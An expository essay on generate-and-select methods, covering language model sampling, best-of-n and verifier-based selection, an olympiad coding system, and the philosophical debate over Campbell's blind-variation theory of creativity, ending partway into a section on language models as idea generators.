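# When generating many candidates and selecting among them produces real insight

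## Generating candidates and choosing among them: the parts and the question

Generate-and-select methods solve a problem in two stages. One process produces many possible answers, and another decides which to keep. Plant breeders work this way, and so do chemists who screen thousands of compounds for a drug. AI developers now use it to get better answers from language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing.

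Suppose a programmer needs a function that merges overlapping appointments in a calendar. A language model writes 100 versions of it. The programmer runs each version against a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs. Ninety-seven versions fail at least one test. The programmer keeps one of the three that pass and deletes the rest.

The model is the *generator*, the part that produces candidates; a human mind or genetic mutation can fill the same role. Each of the 100 versions is a *candidate*. The test suite is the *selector*, or judge. In other cases the selector may be a proof checker, an experiment, a learned scoring model or a person. A test suite is also a *verifier*, because it passes or fails each candidate without comparing it with the others. *Retention* is what happens to the winner. Here the program goes into the calendar and the process ends, but in some systems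 the winner is used to produce the next batch of candidates, which makes retention much more important.

A generator's *hit rate*, the probability that a single candidate is truly good, measures how well it does on a given problem. Three passes in 100 candidates suggest a hit rate of about 3% if the tests pass every good candidate and no bad ones, which may not be the case.

It is not obvious where the credit for the calendar program should go. The model wrote it along with 97 failures, with nothing to distinguish it from them. The test suite, which cannot write code, identified the program that worked.

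### Why repeated answers differ

A language model produces text in small units, called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole text $s$ of $k$ tokens:

$$p(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To write an answer, the software computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called *sampling* from a model.

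Suppose that after the first line of the calendar function, the model gives probability 0.6 to a token that opens a loop and 0.4 to a token that calls a sorting routine. Out of 100 samples, about 60 will open the loop and 40 will call the sorting routine. The probability of each later token depends on the text before it, so the two groups end up as quite different programs.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer, but in practice the answer often varies. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the main cause to server load, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together. That number affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects the rounding.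 To get varied candidates deliberately, people raise the temperature. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), a study of models that turn machine code back into readable source code, used six settings from 0 to 1, so that the pool mixed the model's most confident answers with more diverse ones.

### Three ways to select

In *best-of-n sampling*, the generator produces n candidates independently and the system keeps the one that the selector scores highest. The selector is often a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. As Liu and colleagues point out, best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the generator and works with almost any model. However, it always returns a candidate, even when all n are bad.

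A system with a verifier can instead draw candidates one at a time and stop at the first that passes. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that the average number of draws is one divided by the acceptance rate, so a verifier that accepts 2% of the generator's candidates will need 50 draws on average. The acceptance rate differs from the hit rate because it counts every candidate that passes, good or bad, so a lax verifier ends the search sooner.

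Working systems mix the two methods. When Anthropic released the language model *Claude Sonnet 4.5* in September 2025, it published two scores on a set of 500 software problems. The model scored 77.2% with single attempts. It scored 82.0% when Anthropic ran several attempts at each problem in parallel, threw out those that broke the tests already visible in the project, and had a scoring model choose among the rest.

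*Search in rounds* adds memory. The system generates a batch, selects from it, and feeds the winners and their results into the next batch. A recent example comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem divides into subtasks that earn partial credit, and a contestant may submit at most 50 programs per problem. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, built a system that works through each problem in five rounds:

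1. The model writes up to 200 programs.
2. Local software discards the invalid ones, groups the rest by similarity and picks ten representatives, without access to any official score.
3. The contest's evaluator scores those ten on each subtask.
4. The next round's instructions contain the best score so far on every subtask and three earlier programs. The system chooses these three so as to preserve what already works, attack what doesn't, and keep some variety.

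On the 2025 problems, the smaller of the two models scored 291 points out of 600 with one program per problem. When the evaluator graded 200 programs per problem and counted the best result on each subtask, the total was 461, but no contestant may submit 200 programs. Ten submissions, picked from a pool of up to 200, earned 360.6 in the first round, so the local selector probably missed about 100 points' worth of good work in the pool. After five rounds and 50 submissions, the total was 468, above the gold-medal line of 438.3. The five rounds could use up to 1,000 programs, so the 468 and 461 totals are not directly comparable. A larger model, specially prepared for the 2026 contest and run under the contestants' limits on time and submissions, scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

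The missing 100 points show why it helps to measure the generator and the selector separately. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* does this by fixing the pool of candidates before any selector runs, so any difference between two selectors' results must come from the selectors. A random pick from the pool gives a floor, which reflects the generator alone. An ideal judge, which returns a candidate that passes every functional test whenever the pool contains one, gives a ceiling that no selector can exceed. A real selector's contribution is how far it raises the result from the floor towards the ceiling.

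### The score and the quality

A selector chooses candidates by their score, but the user cares about their quality. Liu and colleagues write $\hat r$ for the learned reward, which the system can compute, and $u$ for the true utility, which nobody observes directly. The score is the quality plus some error. Suppose one candidate has a quality of 7 and a score of 7, and another has a quality of 5 but a score of 8 because the judge overrates it by 3. Best-of-n sampling keeps the second. Among many candidates, the one with the top score tends to be good, overrated, or a bit of both, and the user cannot tell which from the score alone.

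Even a test suite leaves a gap of this kind. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with automated tests that decide whether a proposed change, or patch, solves each problem. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a human or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these broke other code or did not really solve the problem, while others worked but fell short of the project's style standards. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

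That figure already allows for maintainers being unreliable judges too. METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%. METR rescaled the results so that an approval rate of 34% counts as 50%. The AI systems, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would, and METR does not treat the result as a limit on their ability. The result is still strong evidence about tests, because it shows that maintainers had requirements for a patch beyond what the tests checked.

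"True quality" therefore depends on the purpose. An ugly patch that works is good for someone who will run it once but bad for someone who must maintain it for ten years. The gap also varies widely between fields. If a mathematician has stated a theorem correctly, a proof that passes a sound proof checker is almost certainly valid, though the checker doesn't measure whether the theorem was worth proving. The gap is much larger for a reward model that predicts which answer people will like.

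### What people mean by an insight

"Insight" is a word of praise, and people who use it of a selected result may mean any of three things.

Often they mean that the result is *correct and new*. This is close to what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives as new and valuable. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates what is new to its creator from what is new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz got there first, because it was new to Newton. The distinction is hard to apply to language models, since a program that looks new to its user may have been in the training text.

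Others mean that the result came from *more than luck*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Dustin Stokes's argument that "creative" is a term of praise and that we don't rightly praise what is accidental. Whether a generate-and-select method succeeds by luck depends on whether we judge a single draw or the whole procedure. With a hit rate of 3%, any one good calendar program is a lucky draw, but a procedure that delivers a good program nearly every time someone runs it is not lucky, even though nobody could have predicted which draw would succeed.

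This second sense is easy to confuse with a measure of creativity that points the other way. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defines the creativity of an idea as

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the idea comes up at the outset, $u$ is its usefulness, and $v$ is how far its creator already knew that it would be useful. An unusual idea ($p = 0.1$) that works well ($u = 0.9$) and began as an informed hunch ($v = 0.5$) scores about 0.41. The maximum of 1 goes to an extremely valuable discovery that its finder neither looked for nor foresaw. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, score the research proposals of AI systems by the same formula. A high score there means that the idea was rare, useful and hard to foresee. It is no evidence that anything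 better than luck produced it, and by construction the formula rewards ignorance of the outcome.

The remaining sense is *understanding*, meaning that someone or something grasps why the result holds. Selection does not supply this. If the programmer installs the calendar function without reading it, the program is correct and came from a reliable procedure, but nobody understands it. Someone may still come to understand it later by reading the code and seeing why it works.

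### Blindness, and four conditions

Psychologists and philosophers argued over much of this long before language models existed. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, meaning trials made without knowing which will succeed, followed by selection. The argument over the word "blind" lasted half a century, and Simonton notes that Campbell never required the trials to be random. The argument matters for deciding how much credit the generator and the selector each deserve for a result. If the trials are blind, the generator supplies only quantity and the knowledge comes from the selector, but if they are guided, a good part of the answer was already in the generator. This is hard to test with human inventors because most of their failed trials go unrecorded, but researchers can run the same language model a thousand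 times, count the failures and swap the selector. They can also withhold information from the model, as Xu and colleagues did to test whether models told less about a task would produce more original ideas.

Whether selection produces insight depends mainly on four conditions. One is the hit rate, the share of candidates that are good. A selector adds little when half the candidates are good, but if only one in a million is, almost nothing useful comes out without a selector.

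The chance that at least one candidate is good depends on both the hit rate and the number of candidates. How fast that chance grows with more candidates depends on the generator, and a single sample is a poor guide to it. On the 2025 olympiad, the two general-purpose models of Ficek and colleagues scored 291 and 304 points with one program per problem. With 200 programs, they scored 461 and 505, widening the gap from 13 points to 44.

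More draws also give a faulty judge more chances to make a mistake, so the value of a large n depends on how reliable the judge is. Mukherjee and colleagues note that most of the theory of these methods assumes an accurate verifier, which is seldom available in practice.

The last condition is what the system carries from round to round. The olympiad's evaluator scores every subtask, and the two models that Ficek and colleagues tested gained 108 and 158 points between the first and fifth rounds. On the 2025 finals of a university contest, where the evaluator reports only whether a program solved the whole problem, the same procedure gained less than one problem out of twelve and soon levelled off. Ficek and colleagues suspect that a pass or fail result provides too little information for the next round.

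## Is the making of new ideas blind or guided?

The olympiad system included the scores on each subtask in the instructions for the next round, so the judge's standards influenced what the model wrote. Donald Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention is about a searcher who has run out of such information and has to try something anyway.

Campbell argued roughly that a person who already knows an idea will work learns nothing by trying it, so a real gain in knowledge has to come from a step beyond what the person knows. Nobody can tell beforehand whether such a step will succeed. Campbell called this "fumbling in the dark" (quoted in Cziko, 1995, *Universal Selection Theory*). Most steps fail, and the person notices and keeps the few that succeed.

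A blind search need not be random. Someone looking for a light switch in a dark room may sweep a hand along the wall from left to right without knowing where the switch is. Simonton counts systematic searches as blind for this reason.

People often search well, which is a difficulty for the view that new ideas are made blindly. A mechanic whose customer's car won't start checks the battery long before the seat belts. Campbell attributed this to earlier trials. In his view, a search that looks wise draws on "already achieved wisdom of some general sort", a phrase that Stein and Lipton (1989) take up in his defence in *Where Guesses Come From*. Other mechanics learned slowly, by trial and error, which parts tend to fail, and this one has inherited their knowledge.

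Campbell used the term *vicarious selectors* for stored results that stand in for direct trials. An animal without eyes discovers a wall by walking into it, while an animal that can see rejects the same route without taking it, so sight stands in for the collision. A person can reject the route without even looking, by thinking about it. Campbell described these as nested processes of trial and error, first in movement, then through the senses, then in "thought trials". Each one spares the organism many trials that would take more effort or carry more risk.

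The idea predates 1960. In 1855, four years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain wrote that "the only hope of success is to multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments". According to Simonton, Darwin bought Bain's book on a family friend's recommendation but never read it. At about the same time as Campbell, the philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view, that science proceeds by conjecture and refutation. He opposed what he called the bucket theory of the mind, in which the mind takes in observations and sound ideas form from them.

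Campbell wanted to explain any good fit between two things, whether an organism and its surroundings or a theory and the world. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell say that variation and selection is the form of explanation best suited to such cases. The immune system is a good test because selection had a serious rival explanation there. Antibodies are proteins that recognise germs by fitting their shape. In the first half of the twentieth century, many immunologists thought the germ acted as a mould and the antibody folded around it. Cziko calls this kind of process instruction, and compares it to pushing a brass blank into a lock and cutting the key where the lock has left its marks.

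Experiments eventually went against the mould theory. The body shuffles pieces of genes to make millions of different antibodies before it encounters the germ. Cells whose antibodies happen to fit the germ then multiply, their descendants mutate, and those whose antibodies fit best multiply again. Campbell's scheme describes this process very well, though the experiments could have supported the mould theory instead.

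It is much less clear whether the scheme also describes a chemist thinking at a desk. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), Simonton suggests that the argument may have stayed unresolved because neither side defined "creativity" or "blindness".

### Three meanings of "blind"

*Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) separates three meanings people have given to blind variation: random, undirected, and unjustified. An example from Cziko helps to tell them apart. A thief has stolen a bank card with a four-digit code, so there are 10,000 possible codes, and a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one.

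If the thief draws codes out of a hat, so that all of them are equally likely, the guesses are *random*. If the thief counts upwards from 0000, the guesses are no longer random but are still *undirected*, because being correct does nothing to bring a code up sooner. If the thief knows that people like to use birthdays and tries dates first, the guesses are partly directed, because the habit that led the owner to choose 1507 is also the reason the thief tries it early. They are still *unjustified*, since a thief who types 1507 doesn't know whether the machine will accept it.

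The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for what changed is *coupling*. Variation and selection are coupled to the extent that the same factors produce the candidates and determine which ones survive, and decoupled when the two sets of factors are unrelated.

For genes, the philosopher Elliott Sober has put the condition formally. Let $m_{A\to a}$ be the probability that gene variant $A$ mutates into variant $a$, let $m_{a\to A}$ be the probability of the reverse, and let $w$ be fitness. Mutation is directed towards $a$ if

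$$m_{A\to a} > m_{a\to A} \quad \text{because} \quad w(a) > w(A)$$

Mutation is directed only if certain mutations occur because they would be useful. If gene variant $A$ turns into $a$ ten times as often as $a$ turns into $A$, simply because of their chemistry, mutation is biased but still undirected, even if $a$ happens to be the better variant and the bias helps. Ultraviolet light likewise raises mutation rates without favoring useful mutations.

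Kronfeldner points out that Campbell himself overstated what blindness requires. In 1960 Campbell wrote that correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones at any point in a series. That would require equal probabilities, a stronger condition than biologists place on mutation. In 1974 he tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new word did not catch on.

Undirected and unjustified variation belong on a single scale from no coupling to total coupling, but the two definitions divide it at opposite ends.

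| Coupling | What the thief does | Undirected? | Unjustified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tries codes in numerical order | Yes | Yes |
| Partial | Tries dates first | No | Yes |
| Total | Has watched the owner type the code | No | No |

Most real thinking is somewhere in the middle row. A critic and a defender of Campbell can agree on everything the thief with the list of dates does, yet the critic can call it "guided" and the defender can call it "blind".

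Kronfeldner prefers the biologists' sense. She argues that people who claim thought resembles evolution should take their definition from evolution, not adjust it until the comparison works. That seems right for testing the comparison. But "unjustified" is more useful for deciding whether a search needs a selector at all, because only the thief who watched the owner can do without testing his guess on the machine.

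### Kekulé and the experts

Critics of Campbell, among them the philosopher Paul Thagard, the psychologist Robert Sternberg and the computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta, hold that new ideas are directed in the biologists' sense. Thagard, as quoted by Stein and Lipton, argues that, unlike genes, "theories have people trying to make them better". Thinkers facing a problem recall what they know about the subject, which makes some ideas likely to occur to them and others almost impossible. Even Stein and Lipton, who side with Campbell, remark that an astronomer's new hypothesis is usually about asteroids, not steroids.

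Kronfeldner's main example is the German chemist August Kekulé, who worked out the structure of benzene in the 1860s. Benzene has six carbon and six hydrogen atoms. Kekulé had helped establish that carbon forms four bonds, and a simple open chain of six carbons has room for fourteen hydrogens, so benzene seemed to have far too few. Closing the chain into a ring with some double bonds accounts for the six hydrogens. Kekulé's knowledge of bonds and of benzene's behaviour made a structure of this sort likely to occur to him, and he then used the same knowledge to judge it. The idea's production and selection were therefore coupled, because they depended partly on the same knowledge.

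The coupling was only partial, since other chemists knew much of what Kekulé knew and didn't think of a ring. Kronfeldner allows that coincidences, things outside the thinker's existing knowledge of the problem, also play a part. The famous story that the ring came to Kekulé in a dream doesn't help either side much, because even if it is true, his knowledge of chemistry may have shaped the dream.

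When Dasgupta added three more cases, Simonton objected that a handful of historical examples could not settle the matter. Kronfeldner therefore turns to more general research. The psychologist Howard Gardner compared the lives of famous creators and found that they usually studied their field for about ten years before doing anything important in it. In laboratory studies, experts do better than novices on problems that call for some creativity. Even the mental processes that sound most haphazard depend on knowledge. For instance, in *spreading activation*, one memory makes related memories easier to recall, and which memories are related depends on how the person's knowledge is organised. The philosopher Margaret Boden reports that EURISKO, an early "creative" computer program, also needed a good deal of specialist knowledge to keep it from producing masses of nonsense.

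This is good evidence that knowledge matters, but weaker evidence about whether it improves the generation of ideas or their selection. An expert who solves more problems than a novice may be having better ideas, or may be having the same ideas and rejecting the bad ones faster, perhaps too fast to notice. A higher score fits either explanation because it measures generation and selection together. The astronomer's hypotheses are better evidence on this point, since it is hard to believe that astronomers first consider steroids and then reject them.

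Accidental discoveries raise the same difficulty. Alexander Fleming was not looking for penicillin when he found it, but his training prepared him to see that the mould in his dish was worth attention. Kronfeldner counts this as guided too, provided recognising the find is part of forming the hypothesis. If recognition is part of selection instead, the accident supplied the candidate and Fleming used his knowledge to select it. When one person both generates and selects ideas, where we draw the line between the two is partly a matter of choice.

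### Can blindness be defended?

Campbell's defenders accept most of this. By 1974, Popper had agreed that creative guesses are guided, but he still called them blind. Kronfeldner examines three ways of arguing that guesses are both guided and blind, and rejects one as trivial, one as confused and one as insufficiently supported by evidence.

*Selectionists* reply that guidance is compatible with their theory as long as selection is still needed. Nobody has true foresight, and observation does not give people correct theories directly, so they must produce ideas that may be wrong and then reject the ones that are. Kronfeldner agrees but objects that this is true by definition, because discovering something means finding out what one did not already know. A God who foresaw everything could never be creative in this sense. The claim also fits every mechanism that psychologists have proposed,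 so it does not explain any of them.

Campbell's claim that knowledge comes from trial and selection is not entirely empty. One author whom Cziko quotes points out that we can imagine worlds in which knowledge comes through prayer or meditation, and that Campbell and Popper were arguing against a view, held by many philosophers, that the mind passively absorbs knowledge. The mould theory of antibodies was a similar claim, and it was false. Cziko also thinks that Campbell went too far if he meant that every process that produces a good fit works by selection. Copying a program onto a computer gives it a new ability without trial and error, though somebody had to write and debug the program first.

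Within the psychology of discovery, however, Kronfeldner's verdict holds. Hardly anyone there believes in perfect foresight or passive absorption, so denying them adds little. The reply also leaves out how often guesses succeed, which matters most in practice. A searcher whose guesses succeed half the time and one whose guesses succeed once in a million are both guessing without justification, and both need a selector, but the second needs far more candidates.

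The *bias* reply is that evolution is guided in the same way as thought. Stein and Lipton base it on preadaptation. A wing is too complex to appear in a single mutation, so it must have developed from something simpler, perhaps a half-wing that was good for trapping insects. Once an animal has half-wings, wings become possible, and an arm in the same place becomes very unlikely. Past selection has narrowed what can come next. Stein and Lipton argue that a scientist's rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, do the same. A scientist may look for testable hypotheses, change the old theory as little as the data allow, or copy the form of a famous solution. Each habit restricts the new ideas, and they say each survived from earlier trials.

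Kronfeldner answers that this treats two causes of bias as one. A half-wing reflects past selection, whereas coupling means that the present standard of selection influences which candidates appear. In biology the two are easy to distinguish. A giraffe's neck results from earlier rounds of selection, but the tall tree that now determines which giraffes eat is not a product of the giraffe's evolution and does not cause mutations for longer necks. In Kekulé's case the two coincide. His knowledge of chemistry, like the neck, had survived earlier tests. Like the tree, it was also the standard by which he would judge the ring, but unlike the tree, it helped to produce the new candidate.

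Her claim can be checked against what Stein and Lipton wrote.

They hold that coupling is unnecessary because data shape a scientist's heuristics, which in turn restrict the next conjecture. But if the standard of judgement shapes the next candidate, even through several intermediate steps, that is coupling. Their separate historical claim, that today's good guesses come from earlier blind ones, may well be true, and Kronfeldner's objection does not refute it.

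Stein and Lipton do not establish that claim, though. A heuristic may rest on a series of earlier heuristics, and they say that the series must end in blind guesses if the theory is to work. This only gives the theory's supporters a reason to hope that it does. They also argue, plausibly, that most heuristics can be neither inborn nor derived from observation, but it doesn't follow that people hit on them blindly.

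According to the *hidden chaos* reply, the mind may shuffle ideas blindly and unconsciously in great numbers, with only the promising ones reaching awareness. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested this in 1908, and Simonton developed it in the 1980s. Stein and Lipton illustrate the principle with a swindle described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A con man writes to, say, 1,024 gamblers, telling half that team A will win its next match and half that it will lose. He then repeats this with only those who received the correct forecast. After five matches, 32 people have seen five correct forecasts in a row and may well pay for the sixth.

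Evidence of the discarded ideas is hard to find. If unconscious shuffling produces insights, a longer break from a problem should allow more shuffling and so produce more insights. The psychologist Colleen Seifert and colleagues tested this in 1995 and found that the length of the break made no difference by itself. Insight became considerably more likely when people had first got stuck and then came across a chance clue during the break. As Kronfeldner says, this favours a different explanation, in which a prepared mind makes use of a chance clue, though it does not rule out unconscious shuffling.

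Her conclusion that the evidence is insufficient therefore still holds for unconscious shuffling. It doesn't cover another possibility that Stein and Lipton mention, that people consciously consider many ideas and later forget the failures. Notebooks and drafts often record such failures. These records show that the creator could not tell in advance what would work, but not that the attempts were undirected.

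### Simonton's formulas

Simonton has since given up a good deal. He once called the theory Darwinian and equated blind variations with random ones, and now regards both as distortions of what Campbell wrote. In their place he offers definitions. Besides the formula for creativity, $c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$, there is one for *sightedness*, the degree to which an idea is guided. It uses the same initial probability $p$, usefulness $u$ and prior knowledge $v$:

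$$s = p\,u\,v$$

An idea is more blind the closer $v$ is to zero. The informed hunch that scored about 0.41 for creativity has a sightedness of only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045.

| Idea | $p$ | $u$ | $v$ | $c$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Educated guess, moderately likely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
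| Informed hunch, unlikely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.045 |
| Valuable discovery by pure accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Simonton uses the educated guess, which scores the same on both measures, to show that an idea can be guided and blind at once. Kronfeldner had denied that blindness comes in degrees, but here too her definition differs from his. She meant undirected variation, which has no coupling at all.

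Do these definitions make the theory true by stipulation? To a large extent they do. Neither $(1-p)$ nor $u$ can be greater than 1, so $c$ can never be greater than $1-v$. An idea that scores 0.8 for creativity must have a $v$ of 0.2 or less, whatever human minds are like. A little more algebra gives

$$\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{s} \le 1$$

so a high score on either measure forces a low score on the other. Simonton also plotted 10,000 hypothetical combinations of the three quantities and found that highly sighted ideas had low creativity. The plot is a picture of the formulas and contains no data about people.

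Simonton admits that the theory now looks like a tautology, and that anyone can reject it by rejecting the definition. Suppose a chemist designs an unusual compound, confident from theory that it will work, and it does. The compound is creative by the standard definition, which requires an idea to be new and valuable. It scores close to zero on Simonton's formula because the chemist was not surprised. Simonton would question the example, since a rational person who knows that an idea will work should think of it at once. But people can be slow to think of an idea even when they already have good reason to believe it will work.

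Simonton's better answer is that the theory makes predictions. If creators can't tell which ideas will work, they should produce many that fail, and the good ideas should be scattered through the series, so that creators sometimes return to one they had put aside. Simonton finds both patterns in Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica*. The poet Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily corrected drafts of her nineteen-line poem "One Art". Simonton concedes that single cases can illustrate the theory but not confirm it. He says the theory would be refuted as an account of exceptional creativity if we found that highly creative people generally get their best ideas on the first try.

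These predictions could fail, so they go beyond the definition, but they are poor tests of whether ideas are guided. A guided searcher with a hit rate of 10% also averages nine failures per success. Scattered successes are a little more informative, because a thief guessing a code who tries dates first will succeed early more often than late. But if training doubled the chance of success for each of a songwriter's attempts, the good songs would be scattered just as before.

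It is not entirely clear what $v$ measures, either. Simonton describes it as the creator's knowledge, but one of his examples suggests that it is a hit rate, the chance that a given candidate is right. When James Watson was fitting together models of the four bases of DNA, he knew that one of four combinations had to work, and Simonton sets $v$ at about 0.25 for each. On this reading, a search is blind when its hit rate is low, which researchers can measure without asking what the creator knew.

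### Finished works and moving standards

Simonton once made a more exact prediction, called the *equal-odds rule*. Under this rule, the share of a creator's works that succeed does not depend on how many the creator produces. If one composer writes 100 songs and has 10 hits, another who writes 200 should have about 20. Simonton also reported that this share stays level over a career, even as the creator gains knowledge, which might suggest that knowledge does little to improve the guesses.

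Simonton lists several studies that have challenged the rule, by Aaron Kozbelt, by Richard Hass and Robert Weisberg (who examined the careers of two American songwriters), and by Boris Forthmann and colleagues. He now accepts that he had confused two claims. People who produce more do tend to have more successes, but that does not mean the *proportion* of successes is constant.

He has also stopped treating the rule as a test of Campbell's theory. A finished song contains many ideas that have all survived the composer's own selection, and the public decides whether it is a hit, so it is not a trial in Campbell's sense. This argument is convenient for him, since his prediction has run into trouble, but it is sound. It also implies that the rule would not have supported blindness even if it had held. Kronfeldner made the same point in 2009 and added that data pooled from many different situations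 may look random whatever goes on in the creator's head.

Gabora (2013) raises a deeper problem about the *Guernica* sketches. Each sketch affects the standard by which the artist judges the next, so the artist isn't choosing among them the way a breeder picks the best puppy from a litter. Gabora concludes that selection is the wrong model for the sketches.

Simonton's formulas avoid part of the difficulty, because $u$ is an idea's usefulness at the time when the creator settles the final product. All the sketches are then judged by the same standard, but Picasso did not have that standard when he drew the early ones. A sketch may have served his goal in the first week well and his final goal poorly. In retrospect, the series may look like unpredictable hits and misses even if he knew quite well what he was doing at every step, so uneven quality is weak evidence of blindness when the goal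 changes during the work.

Gabora's point shows that influence can run in both directions. In Toulmin's coupling, the standard of selection affects which candidates appear, and in Picasso's case the candidates also changed the standard. Selection still took place, since Picasso kept some elements and dropped others. A painting is much harder to analyse than cases where the standard stays fixed, such as a thief guessing a bank machine's code or an evaluator scoring entries in a programming contest.

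### How much coupling?

The two sides disagree mostly about the word "blind" and rather little about the facts. Both accept that knowledge narrows the search and that creators often cannot tell which of their ideas will succeed. Kronfeldner describes large parts of the debate as much ado about nothing. That is a little harsh, because it is still an open question how strongly the factors that select candidates also influence which candidates appear, and the answer differs from case to case.

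Suppose that one cardholder in five uses a date as their four-digit code. A thief who tries 366 codes at random, without repeats, has a 3.7% chance of finding the right one, while a thief who tries all 366 possible dates has a 20% chance. Neither thief knows whether the next code will work, but knowing cardholders' habits makes the second more than five times as likely to succeed in the same number of attempts.

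The same comparison is possible for any generator if someone can count its failures. The experimenter keeps the selector fixed, changes what the generator knows, and compares the hit rates. This is seldom practical with human inventors. Nobody can find out, for example, how many structures Kekulé would have tried if he had known less chemistry.

A higher hit rate is not always worth having. Stein and Lipton note that a heuristic makes some discoveries possible and rules out others, and a scientist who relies on the wrong one can miss the answer. The thief with the list of dates does much better over the first 366 attempts, but if the thief tries only dates, the search will fail four times out of five, however long it goes on.

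## Language models as generators of ideas

Researchers can control what information they give a language model about a problem by changing the prompt, which is the model's input text. Whether the model's answers are "blind" depends on which of the three meanings we use.

Some of a language model's outputs are much more likely than others. For example, a model asked for a sorting program will hardly ever write a recipe.

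A language model's candidates are also directed, because the model gets its probabilities from text that people had already selected. Writers threw away drafts, editors turned down manuscripts, and programmers fixed bugs before they published their code. Plenty of errors survived, but methods that work appear in the text far more often than they would if nobody had checked anything. The training text therefore preserves the results of past selection, as do the rules of thumb that Stein and Lipton attribute to scientists. This doesn't settle whether the people who wrote the text were themselves guessing blindly.

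Past selection alone would not count as coupling for Kronfeldner, who would also ask whether the standard that will judge the new candidates influences which ones appear. That standard can influence a language model's candidates in two ways. The prompt usually includes the problem and often the scoring criteria. Many developers also train models by rewarding successful attempts, such as programs that pass their tests. If a test suite later screens the model's programs, the past and present standards match, as they did for Kekulé.

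### Can anyone tell which ideas will work?

The answers can still be *unjustified*. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from AI papers and asked which had done better in the experiments. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the language model GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. Both methods in each pair came from a published paper, so the test left out obviously bad ideas.

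After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy. A system that has learned from thousands of results can therefore partly predict whether an idea will work, even when a specialist has no justification for expecting it to. The trained system beat the specialists by only seven of their 45 pairs, so its advantage over them is much less certain than the gain from training.

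Reviewers can also consistently overrate a language model's ideas before they are tested. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from either experts or a language model. Once reviewers could see the results, their scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts'. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that effectiveness scores fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the model's ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the experts', so the model's ideas scored higher only before they were carried out.

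### Telling the generator less

Xu and colleagues tested Campbell's theory on AI research systems by limiting the information in the prompt. They used five models and 12 tasks that a computer can score, such as planning a spacecraft's route from Earth to Saturn, or ranking genes by how strongly their activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. They generated each candidate in two steps. First, a model read a description of the task, searched the scientific literature, and proposed borrowing one mechanism from one paper. Then they supplied the full task in a second prompt and requested a program that used the mechanism. An evaluator ran the program and scored it.

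Another model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the shortened descriptions, four for each task. One description of the gene task mentions only samples on a grid and asks which features vary in an organised way across it. A fuller one mentions genes and tissue. Xu and colleagues measured the information in a description $I$ by how much easier it makes the full problem statement $S$ to predict:

$$\text{inf}(I) = H(S) - H(S \mid I)$$

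Here $H(S)$ is the number of bits a language model needs to encode the full statement, and $H(S \mid I)$ is the number it needs when given the description. The two gene descriptions are worth about 11 and 22 bits.

The scoring follows Simonton's formula for creativity, which multiplies originality, utility and non-obviousness. For originality, a model grouped each batch of 112 proposals by idea. An idea that occurs once scores 1, one that occurs ten times scores about 0.51, and one that fills the whole batch scores 0. Utility is the program's measured improvement over a baseline, as a fraction of the best improvement found on that task. For non-obviousness, another model judged how strongly existing knowledge already suggested that the idea would work, and a weaker suggestion gives a higher score.

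As the descriptions became more informative, originality and non-obviousness fell substantially. The share of proposals that ranked in the top 1% for creativity or utility generally fell too.

Xu and colleagues also ran the same prompt with the full task description, and three prompts from *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026). One asks for analogies with other fields, one asks for solutions from other fields without analogies, and the plainest asks for whatever would help most. The creativity and utility figures below are averages for the top 1% of proposals, about one in each batch of 112. The last column converts originality into the number of equally common ideas that would give the same score.

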